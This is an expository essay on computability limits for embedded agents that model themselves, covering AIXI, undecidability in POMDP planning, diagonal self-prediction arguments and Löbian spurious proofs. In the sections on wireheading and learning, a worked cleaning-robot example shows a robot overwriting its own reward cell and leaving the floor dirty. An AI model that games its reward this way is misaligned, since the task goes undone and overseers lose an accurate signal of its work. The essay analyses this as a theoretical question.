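# Whether embedded agents that model themselves can compute optimal policies

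## The question and the concepts it needs

An embedded agent is a decision-making system that runs on part of the world it acts in. A cleaning robot is one, because its processor is in the room it cleans. Most of the theory of such systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. That theory usually treats the program as separate from its world, observing it through one channel and acting on it through another. This is accurate enough for a chess program, but less so when other parts of the world can read, copy or change the program's code.

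Embedding also brings in self-reference, because a complete model of the world would include the agent and its deliberations about what to do. In a 2022 forum exchange about agents that tamper with their own reward, a commenter raised the possibility that no computer may therefore be able to work out the best course of action, just as no computer can work out for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). This suggestion combines three questions: whether an embedded agent can find an optimal policy, meaning the rule of behaviour that earns the most reward; whether the self-reference really runs into the halting problem; and whether learning can bring an agent to policies that tamper with its reward. Answering "no" to any one of these leaves the others open.

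### Policies and their value

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out in full the standard formalism, in which an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π is a function that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every possible history, including histories the agent will never go through. The environment is also a function, which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward given the history and the latest action.

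Rewards added up for ever could come to infinity, so each time step gets a weight γₜ, and the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy π after a history h is then the expected weighted reward still to come:

V(π, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. After every history, an optimal policy has the highest possible value, and an ε-optimal policy comes within ε of that value.

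Suppose the cleaning robot works for only two steps, with weights 1 and 0.9, so Γ₁ is 1.9. In step one it can sweep, which earns 0.5 and fills its dust bag, or empty the bag, which earns nothing and jams the bag one time in five. In step two it can sweep or return to its dock. Sweeping then earns 1 with an empty bag, 0.1 with a full one and 0 with a jammed one, while docking always earns 0.2. We solve this backwards, starting with step two, where the robot should sweep if the bag is empty and dock otherwise. With that choice fixed, sweeping first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68, and emptying first is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.756. Dividing by Γ₁ gives 0.358 and 0.398.

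So the optimal policy empties the bag first, although sweeping gives more reward immediately. A policy that sweeps first and then acts optimally has a value 0.04 lower, so it is ε-optimal for any ε above 0.04. This ranking depends on the weights. If the second weight were 0.5, sweeping first would be better, by 0.60 to 0.42 before the division. The robot has sixteen deterministic policies (two first actions times eight ways of responding to the three situations that may follow), so a computer could try them all.

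### Agents outside and inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what this formalism takes for granted. Alexei, a dualistic agent, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, an embedded agent, is inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These four complications overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to improve.

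The best-known theoretical agent of Alexei's kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It starts with every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which includes all computable environments, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program describing it. Each new observation shifts weight, by Bayes' rule, towards the environments that made it more likely. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this weighted mixture. AIXI is not computable, so no program can run it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because in its model nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment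 contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

When the environment contains the agent's code, the formalism fails in a way that depends on what the environment does with that code. The environment may change it, as when a power surge or an engineer replaces one policy with another partway through. The formula for V has no term for such a change because it assumes a single policy π throughout.

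It may also predict the robot's behavior from its code. For example, a supervisor might read the robot's program before work starts and hand over the good vacuum cleaner only if the program would dock the robot after a jam. The reward in step one then depends on what the policy would do in step two, in a situation that may never arise. The environment's response no longer depends only on past events and the current action. One can still value each policy by working out what would happen if the robot ran it, but the backward calculation above no longer applies, because it compared actions while holding the environment fixed.

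Demski and Garrabrant raise a related question about copies. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, should one of them reason as though it controlled both? The answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent, which is already fixed in the dualistic picture.

An agent's knowledge of itself can interfere with comparing its options, even when no other agents are present. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To compare her options, she might calculate the expected payoff given that she takes the five. But she gives that event probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. A dualistic agent avoids this problem because its actions are inputs to its model of the world, so it does not have to predict them.

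A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, says that an agent can't fit inside its own head. However, a program can contain a full description of its own code, by a standard trick known as quining, and MIRI allows that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions. Such an agent would have the right model but could work out only a few of its consequences. The obstacle is therefore computation, and any impossibility result has to be about what the agent can compute.

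### Wireheading

The two-step example left out some actions available to an embedded robot. The robot's reward is a number in a physical memory cell that its own processor can write to. Suppose the robot can, as a third option in step one, overwrite the cell so that it reads 1 from step two onward, regardless of the state of the floor. The reward is then 0 in step one and 1 in step two, for a value of 0.9/1.9, or 0.474, compared with 0.398 for the best policy without tampering. Under the formal definition, the optimal policy is now to overwrite the cell and leave the floor dirty.

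This is called wireheading, which means getting high reward by changing the machinery that measures or delivers it instead of doing the task. It is one kind of reward hacking, a wider term for scoring high in a way the designers did not intend. A robot rewarded for each gram of dust it collects might empty its bag onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dust again. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the scale and the memory cell work as built. A better rule for awarding points would stop it, but no rule helps once the robot can write the score itself.

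The example depends on defining reward as whatever number the cell holds, as the formalism does. If reward meant the number the undamaged scoring program would have produced, overwriting would only waste a step, and emptying the bag first would be best again. Claiming that the optimal policy is to wirehead is therefore incomplete without specifying which of the two quantities the policy is supposed to maximise.

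### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide which will happen for any given program and input, and no algorithm can do this in every case.

To prove this, suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "loops" for p running on x. Then we could write a program D that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H says it halts and halts if H says it loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

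Alan Turing's paper, published in January 1937, dealt with problems closely related to the halting problem but never used the word "halt". The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s. Textbooks and lectures commonly credit Turing with proving the halting problem undecidable, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects examples of such statements.

The undecidability of the halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Any one program either halts or runs forever, so one of two trivial programs (one prints "halts", the other prints "loops") gives the correct answer for it. Automatic tools have also proved that certain Windows driver routines always finish.

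D obtains a prediction about itself and does the opposite, and embedded agents can face the same situation. In MIRI's example, someone draws a map of a road still under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road differently, so no map will be accurate. Two agents that each try to predict the other by running the other's program to the end also fail, because neither simulation ever finishes. But this shows only that one way of predicting fails. Two rock-paper-scissors players who could each foresee the other's move would have the same problem, and game theory solves it by having each play every move with probability 1/3. An accurate forecast of those probabilities then gives neither player a reason to change. Reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, extend this use of randomness to agents in general.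 Whether an embedded agent meets the halting problem therefore depends on what it has to predict and how accurately.

### Exact answers, close answers and answers in the limit

"Uncomputable" covers several situations, some much worse than others. A problem is computable in the strongest sense if a program can finish with the exact answer. The best policy for the two-step robot is computable in this sense because a program can list the sixteen policies, calculate the value of each, and choose the one with the highest value.

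Many other quantities have infinitely many digits or depend on an endless future, but a program can still approximate them as closely as required. Given a tolerance ε, it finishes and returns an answer guaranteed to lie within ε of the true value. Mathematicians call these numbers computable too. One example is the value of a policy in a known, computable environment that never ends. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, all the steps after the first 44 together add less than 0.01 to the value, so a program can ignore them if two-digit accuracy is enough. Using such a cut-off, Leike shows that an ε-optimal policy is computable in a computable environment with computable weights. An exactly optimal policy may not be computable, because two actions may be tied. Even if their values agree to a million digits, a program cannot determine from those digits whether the values are equal or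 differ later.

The computation is still impractical, because with only two actions and two possible responses per step, 44 steps allow about 3 × 10²⁶ histories.

A still weaker notion is limit-computability. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge to the right answer, even though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is an example. One can run the given program, guess "loops" while it runs, and switch to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end, but nobody can tell whether a guess of "loops" is final. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, hold that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be at least limit-computable, since ordinary computers cannot even approximate anything that is not. Going further requires some form of oracle, a hypothetical device that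 answers halting questions.

### Four claims about an optimal policy

The claim that an agent can or cannot "compute the optimal policy" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that an optimal policy exists. In the dualistic setting this is nearly always true. Leike cites a theorem that guarantees an optimal policy whenever rewards are bounded, the weights have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many actions and possible percepts. The theorem does not extend to environments that react to the policy itself. Suppose the supervisor reads the probability p with which the robot will dock, and gives a reward of 1 − p if p is above zero and no reward if p is zero. Any positive p can be improved by making it smaller but still positive, and p = 0 is worse than any p between 0 and 1, so no policy is optimal.

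A stronger claim is that some program implements the optimal policy. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, this follows from the existence of an optimal policy. Leike and Hutter observe that only finitely many policies differ within the lifetime, so the best of them fits into a finite table, which a program can contain. They conclude that computability is a meaningful question here only for the function that maps a lifetime to a policy. With an endless future, there may be no such program. For example, an environment could display a new program at every step and reward the robot for saying correctly whether that program halts. An optimal policy exists, which is to always give the right answer, but by Turing's argument no program implements it. This environment is extreme, though, because it has to contain the answers.

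The next claim is that an algorithm can find the right program from a description of the environment. Suppose the robot chooses once between two buttons. The left one gives half a point, and the right one gives a full point if a certain program p ever halts and nothing otherwise. Whatever p is, the optimal policy is a single line, either "press left" or "press right". But an algorithm that took any p and returned the correct line would solve the halting problem. So every task in this family has a one-line optimal program, but no algorithm can find it in every case. This is the distinction people most often overlook when they conclude from "the optimal policy is uncomputable" something about a particular agent in a particular world, where the optimal policy may be trivial.

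The last claim is that a learning process will arrive at the optimal policy. A learner starts without a description of its environment and has to gather evidence by acting, so its actions affect which evidence it gets. Leike proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but he warns that this policy may be far from optimal. If the agent wrongly believes that an alternative is worse, it may never try it and so never discover the mistake. A cleaning robot that has never written to its reward cell can be in this position. Overwriting the cell might take a single line of code and be optimal by a wide margin, but nothing the robot has experienced would show this.

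A robot could also come to overwrite the cell without a self-model or an algorithm for finding optimal policies. It might write to the cell by accident during early random exploration, and a learning rule that strengthens whatever came before a high number would then make it do so more often. Overwriting the cell would not have to be optimal, as long as it produced higher numbers than what the robot had been doing before.

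## Proofs that no algorithm finds the optimal policy in every environment

Optimal behaviour can be uncomputable even for an agent that stands outside its environment and has no beliefs about itself. One example is a game in which the agent sees the text of a program M and pulls one of two levers, once. The environment then runs M, one instruction per time step. If M halts with output 0, the left lever yields a reward of 1 at that step, and if M halts with output 1, the right lever does. Otherwise neither lever yields a reward. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward of 1 at step T is worth 0.9ᵀ⁻¹.

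### Why no rule always picks the better lever

Suppose a rule R takes the text of any program and always finishes and names a best lever. It must output "left" for every program that halts with 0 and "right" for every program that halts with 1. For all other programs either answer is correct, because neither lever gives a reward. R therefore does not have to detect that a program runs forever, which makes its task seem easier than the halting problem.

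It is still impossible, because a program D can obtain its own text by quining and run R on it. If R outputs "left", D halts with output 1, and if R outputs "right", D halts with output 0. R always halts, so D does too, and the lever R outputs pays nothing. Letting R toss coins doesn't help, because D can estimate the probability of each answer and choose its output so that R errs at least a third of the time.

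Logicians call the set of programs that output 0 and the set of programs that output 1 recursively inseparable ("recursive" is an older word for computable). This means that no algorithm can sort all programs into two groups so that every program that outputs 0 is in one group and every program that outputs 1 is in the other, even if it can put the remaining programs in either group.

The proof involves some self-reference, since D contains a copy of R. But the result holds even if the agent has no self-model and M is unrelated to the agent. For example, M could be a program that searches through all proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic and outputs 0 if it finds a proof of a certain statement and 1 if it finds a disproof. Provable and refutable statements are inseparable too, so no algorithm picks the better lever for every program of this type.

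For any fixed M, a one-line program is optimal, as in the two-button example, but no single method works for every M. We can combine all the programs into one environment that draws M at random, with a nonzero chance for each program. An optimal policy for this environment must respond optimally to every M, so no program implements one. An ordinary computer could run this environment, since it only draws a program and runs it, whereas the environment that quizzed the robot about halting had to contain the answers.

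### What 44 steps of simulation achieve

The game becomes easy if the agent can accept a loss of 0.01. It simulates M for 44 steps before choosing. If M halts by then, the agent pulls the lever that matches the output, and if not, it pulls either one. Any reward still to come arrives at step 45 or later and is worth at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so the choice is within 0.01 of the best for every M. Simulating 88 steps brings the loss below 0.0001. These losses are in discounted reward. The value V divides discounted reward by Γ₁, which is 10 here, so the loss in value is ten times smaller.

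The program D does not contradict this, because D has to run R before it can halt and so takes at least as long as R. If R simulates 44 steps and then chooses "left", D halts with output 1, but by then the right lever's payment is worth less than 0.01. If R simulates more steps, D takes longer and the payment is worth even less. Without discounting, a payment in the distant future counts in full, and every deterministic rule loses a whole point on some M.

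### Planning when the state is hidden

The lever game lets the environment run arbitrary programs, but optimal policies can be computed in some simpler environments. The standard example is a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states. The current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. If the agent can see the state, an optimal policy needs only one action per state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that known methods find such a policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem.

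In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent may receive the same observation in several states, as when a cleaning robot cannot tell two identical rooms apart. The agent has to act on its whole history or on its belief, which is the probability it gives to each state. Even two states allow infinitely many beliefs, so a table with one action per state is no longer enough.

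Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem of this kind and every threshold, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above the threshold. A program can calculate the success probability of any given finite plan, but it can't check them all because there is no limit on how long a plan can be.

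The proof starts from an undecidable problem about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of symbols from left to right. Each symbol moves it to a new state at random, with fixed probabilities. Some states are accepting, and a string's acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton ends in one of them. The undecidable problem, called the emptiness problem, is to determine whether any string has an acceptance probability above a given cutpoint.

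An automaton becomes a planning problem when each symbol is an action and the agent cannot see the state. An extra action, "stop", leads from accepting states to a goal and from all other states to a dead end. A plan is then a string of symbols followed by "stop", and it succeeds with the same probability that the automaton accepts the string. A planner that could answer the threshold question would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

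### Why the automaton problem is undecidable

Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, counts three different proofs in the literature, the oldest by Nasu and Honda from 1969. Two of them use the Post Correspondence Problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to arrange pairs in a sequence, in any order and with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same string as the second words. For example, the pair (a, ab) followed by (ba, a) gives "aba" both times. No algorithm can tell for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

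Rote's own proof encodes the letters as the digits 11 and 12 and reads the two joined strings v and w as decimal fractions, 0.v and 0.w. He constructs one matrix for each pair, so that multiplying the matrices joins the words. From the product he obtains the number

−(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|)/99

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This number is positive if the strings are equal and negative if they differ. With only the pair (a, ab), v is 11 and w is 1112, and the result is about −0.0000004. With both pairs the strings agree, and the result is about 0.00000000000001. Further steps turn the matrices into genuine probabilities and the comparison with zero into a comparison with a cutpoint of 1/7.

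The automaton can be very small. In one version, it has seven states and fixed transition probabilities, and only the probabilities of the starting state vary. In planning terms, no algorithm can answer the threshold question for every set of starting probabilities, even when the world is tiny and its laws are completely known.

The margins in this proof are minute, however, and they shrink as the solution gets longer. A planner that tolerates differences of 10⁻¹⁴ could ignore them. The third proof, which Condon and Lipton published in 1989, holds even for a planner that ignores such small differences. It uses an idea of Freivalds for comparing two large numbers with a small memory, which Lipton (2009) explains informally in *the unbounded power of randomness*.

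Suppose a machine with finite memory has to check whether a string contains as many a's as b's. It can't count without limit, but it can check that the two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 1000. It then makes repeated passes over the string, tossing a coin for every a and every b. The a's win a pass if all their coins come up heads and at least one of the b's coins doesn't, and the b's win in the reverse case. The machine stops when either side has won 100 passes. It rejects the string if the other side has won none, and accepts otherwise.

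If the numbers are equal, both letters are equally likely to win each round, and a result of 100 to 0 is almost impossible. If the numbers differ, they differ by at least 1000, so the rarer letter is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to win a round, and that result is nearly certain.

The same kind of comparison can check a written record of a program's computation, one step against the next. A plan can consist of such a record repeated many times, with the hidden state of the world used to check it. If the program halts, repeating a correct record often enough makes success very likely. If the program never halts, every record that ends in a halt contains an error, and success stays unlikely. Even a rough estimate of the best success probability would therefore show whether the program halts.

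### Which reward criteria the result covers

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) covers discounted and undiscounted total reward over an infinite horizon, average reward per step, and avoiding certain states. It also answers a question about infinite horizons that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open. The abstract of Madani, Hanks and Condon's 1999 paper extended the results to approximation without restriction, but the 2003 abstract does so only for undiscounted objectives.

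With discounting, the threshold question is undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing, whose policy is an infinite sequence of actions. *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata* (2017) restates the theorem that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some sequence is worth more than the threshold. A program can still approximate the value of the best sequence as closely as required by ignoring distant rewards, as in the lever game. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two results for a wider class of models, in which an adversary may choose some of the transition probabilities.

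The best value in the discounted problem can be approximated to any precision, but comparing it with a threshold is undecidable. This is only because the two can be exactly equal. Suppose a program keeps refining its approximation and stops once it can place the value above or below the threshold. It stops in every case except an exact tie, where a planner would have least reason to care about the answer.

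| Reward criterion in a POMDP | Threshold question | Approximating the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | decidable | possible, and even exact |
| Discounted reward, infinite horizon | undecidable | possible to any tolerance |
| Undiscounted total reward, infinite horizon | undecidable | impossible in general |
| Average reward per step, infinite horizon | undecidable | impossible in general |

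The undecidable questions remain undecidable even if the agent is restricted to finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that the results for automata concern finite strings, and an agent needs only finite memory to produce one. But nothing limits in advance how much memory the best string will take. If the designer fixes the memory size, only finitely many deterministic controllers are possible, and a program can evaluate each one.

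All these theorems are about how good the best policy is. An algorithm might return good plans without being able to tell whether better ones exist, so the theorems are less directly relevant to finding a policy than the lever game is.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Unlike a planner that is given a description of its environment, AIXI has to infer one from experience, which adds a further source of uncomputability. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever programming language sets the weights of its hypotheses. If some program implemented AIXI's policy, another program could implement an environment that runs the first one alongside the agent. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the first program's output, and 1 at every step from the first mismatch onwards.

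Because this environment is computable, it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight w. In it, AIXI would receive a reward of 0 forever. By a theorem of Hutter's, AIXI's estimate of its own future reward would then approach 0 and eventually fall below w. But the hypothesis has predicted every reward correctly, so its weight is still at least w, and under it a single deviation brings the maximum reward from then on. Deviating is therefore worth at least w in the mixture, which is more than AIXI expects from its own policy. This contradicts the definition of AIXI as the policy with the highest value. The proof uses an environment that predicts the agent, so limits on an agent's predictions of itself need a separate argument.

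Leike and Hutter measure how uncomputable AIXI is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the kind of oracle they require. Level Δ₁ contains the problems an ordinary program can solve. Level Δ₂ contains those a program can solve with a halting oracle, which are the same as the limit-computable problems. Level Δ₃ requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that themselves have a halting oracle, and Δ₄ requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines with the Δ₃ oracle. The table gives the upper bounds they prove for an infinite horizon with discounting.

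| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

In each row, accepting an ε-optimal policy lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to detect ties. It can approximate the values until the action with the highest estimated value is sure to be within ε of optimal, then take that action.

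The lever game belongs in the first row. Like the halting problem, its optimal policy is limit-computable because a program can guess "left" and switch to "right" if M halts with output 1. The 44-step rule is the corresponding ε-optimal policy, which an ordinary program can compute.

Discounting helps less with AIXI than with a computable environment, where an agent can ignore everything beyond some horizon and calculate the rest. AIXI's mixture includes programs that may stop producing observations at any point, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program that has stopped producing them will produce another. An algorithm can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

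Leike and Hutter use this to construct a mixture in which even approximate optimality requires solving the halting problem. At a recognisable point in one of its environments, one action brings a reward of 1/2 at each remaining step. The other brings a reward of 1 at each step if a certain program halts; if the program never halts, the environment eventually ends. They give this environment enough weight that the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum must choose correctly for every program. No ordinary program implements such an agent, though it can still be limit-computable. The proof uses a specially chosen universal machine (the programming language that determines the weights), so it does not establish the same difficulty for every universal machine.

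The last two rows of the table differ because they use different definitions of value. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. Under the iterative definition the first action has zero value, so AIXI takes the second and gets a hundredth of the reward available.

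A recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment then ends, and makes the value easier to compute. Since rewards are never negative, calculating more steps can only add to the total, so a program can approach the value from below. Under the iterative definition, calculating more steps can also lower the total, because some of the histories already counted turn out to end. A fixed finite lifetime also avoids this difficulty, and puts AIXI at the same levels as the middle row.

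Leike and Hutter's statement that AIXI is not limit-computable needs to be read with these definitions in mind. Their proof applies to the iterative definition with an infinite horizon and, again, a specially chosen universal machine. In that setting even ε-optimal policies are not limit-computable. With the recursive definition, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable whatever the universal machine, while their bounds leave open whether the exactly optimal one is. (An agent with a reflective oracle is a different matter, since its policy is optimal only relative to answers that the oracle supplies.)

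### Outside the worst cases

An undecidable problem always has infinitely many instances, because a program could store the answers to any finite number of them. The proofs construct instances that encode computations, and one such family is enough to rule out a method that works on every instance. The proofs contain no estimate of how often comparable instances occur among the problems that robots or other agents meet, and a method that fails on some instances may work on all the others.

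Some restrictions make approximation decidable. Suppose every step has a positive cost and the agent must reach a goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. Then an algorithm can approximate that minimum for any POMDP, even without discounting, although the running time may be doubly exponential. If costs may also be negative, approximation is undecidable again.

Even when an optimal policy is computable, finding it may take too long. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case, which is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability for an agent with a deadline.

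The undecidability of exact optimality also does not make wireheading hard to find. For the robot that can overwrite its reward cell, overwriting beats the best policy without tampering by more than 0.07, so any policy within 0.07 of the optimum must overwrite the cell. A planner with a correct model of this small environment would discover this by calculating a few values to two digits, without having to resolve an exact tie or run an endless computation.

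## Proofs that an agent cannot always predict its own choice

The agent in the lever game needed no self-model. An agent with a self-model faces a different difficulty, because if it has a prediction of its next action, it can choose another action.

Suppose a cleaning robot must either sweep or dock. An engineer has written a program P that takes the text of any control program and outputs "sweep" or "dock" as a forecast of what that program will do. The robot's control program, C, works as follows:

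1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs P on that text and waits for the output.
3. If the output is "sweep" it docks, and if the output is "dock" it sweeps.

P is wrong about C whichever word it outputs. If P never finishes, C waits forever and P makes no forecast. The same is true if P is part of the robot and serves as its self-model.

The contradiction has four requirements. P has to name a single action, since "probably sweep" or "unknown" might accurately describe C. The forecast has to arrive before C acts. P has to work for every program, because a forecaster that made no claim about programs like C would avoid the contradiction. Finally, C must be able to access the forecast and be free to act on it.

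C is still an ordinary program with a definite action. A second forecaster, Q, could run C to the end, including the copy of P inside it, and correctly report what C does. To make Q wrong as well, the robot would have to run Q and have enough time to finish. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that an agent can evade only the predictors that it can simulate in enough detail. An engineer who runs Q on a faster machine and hides the result from the robot will therefore predict its action correctly.

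A robot with the opposite rule does whatever P outputs, so either forecast would be correct. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which self-consistent prediction to disclose. A forecaster may therefore have no correct answer or more than one, depending on how the agent responds to the prediction.

### Having one's own source code

In the first step, C obtains its own text by quining, which may look like the source of the trouble. But quining involves no paradox. An English version of it is an instruction to print a phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:

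Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Some instructions, when followed, reproduce their own full text. Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, is more general. It guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. A program can therefore count its own instructions, or search itself for a forbidden command, and then stop.

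If the program tries to find out what it will do by running a copy of its text to the end, it enters an endless loop. The copy starts by running another copy, which does the same, so no copy ever acts. The loop involves no contradiction, and it occurs even if the robot does not try to defy the forecast. Limiting the number of simulated steps stops the loop, but the simulation then ends before the decision, because a program needs more than 1000 steps to simulate its own first 1000.

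However, a robot can sometimes predict what its control program will do without simulating it. If the program contains the line "if the battery is below 5%, dock", and the battery is at 3%, the robot can read that line and correctly conclude that it will dock.

### Lloyd's argument about deciders

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied the diagonal argument to anything that makes decisions, including people, dogs and phone operating systems. He assumes that a computer can in principle simulate the laws of physics, so every decision process corresponds to a program that takes a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no or never finishes. An extension of Turing's proof shows that no program can determine the outcome for every decider and every question. Any forecaster that is allowed to make mistakes must still fail some of the time, although successively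 better forecasters can lower the failure rate.

Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit T, where failing to answer by the deadline counts as no. Every decision is then computable, because one can run the decider until the deadline and see its answer. But no general forecaster can always finish within T.

We can prove this by numbering all the deciders and supposing that a forecaster f always finishes in time. We could then build a decider g that takes a number k, uses f to predict how decider k answers when given its own number, and gives the opposite answer. Since g would also meet the deadline, it would have a number too. Given that number, g would have to answer the opposite of what it answers, which is impossible. So f must sometimes take longer than T. It need not take astronomically longer, because a method of Hartmanis and Stearns computes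 g in time proportional to T².

Lloyd concludes that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating her entire decision process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. His proof is weaker, showing only that prediction methods that work for all deciders are sometimes slow. If a program does an hour of arithmetic and then answers "no" regardless of the result, its last line is enough to predict its answer. One of Lloyd's own anecdotes also suggests that predicting a decision can take less effort than making it. At lunch in a Santa Fe restaurant, he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known all along he would.

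People can predict themselves in this way too. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, considers cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Someone offered a choice between five dollars and ten can make such a prediction at once. She notes that philosophers have concentrated on unhappy cases such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write.

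### Five dollars or ten

A formal agent can get even this choice wrong if it bases its decision on what it can prove about itself. The first section described a version with probabilities, in which the calculation ended in zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant give code for a version with proofs, in which the agent takes the smaller bill.

The agent has the text of its own program and of the world's program, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes, a 5 or a 10. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none by the end of its search, it takes the 10. This looks safe, because any statement in which x is greater than y ought to be false.

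Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds a proof in which the 5 does better, so it takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, an if-statement with a false condition is true, so "if the agent takes the 10 it gets 0" is true as well.
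5. S is therefore true. Since this reasoning uses only the texts of the two programs, the agent's proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The theorem applies to any system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, the system can prove that L is provable, and combining this with L proves S. So the system can prove that if L is provable, S is provable too. By assumption, it can also prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Together these give "if L is provable, then S is true", which is L. The system has now proved L, so it can prove S.

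An agent with a limited search needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states such a version and uses it to show that the same kind of self-reference can lead to a much better result. Two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. Each copy searches for a proof of length at most k that the other cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. For every k above some threshold, the bounded theorem guarantees that both searches succeed, so both copies cooperate. Each copy correctly predicts the other's choice, and the predictions are true because both copies act on them.

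When the agent with the bills takes the 5, it also makes "if I take the 10 I get 0" true in the logician's sense, because an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. More thinking would not reveal an error. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a statement a spurious proof.

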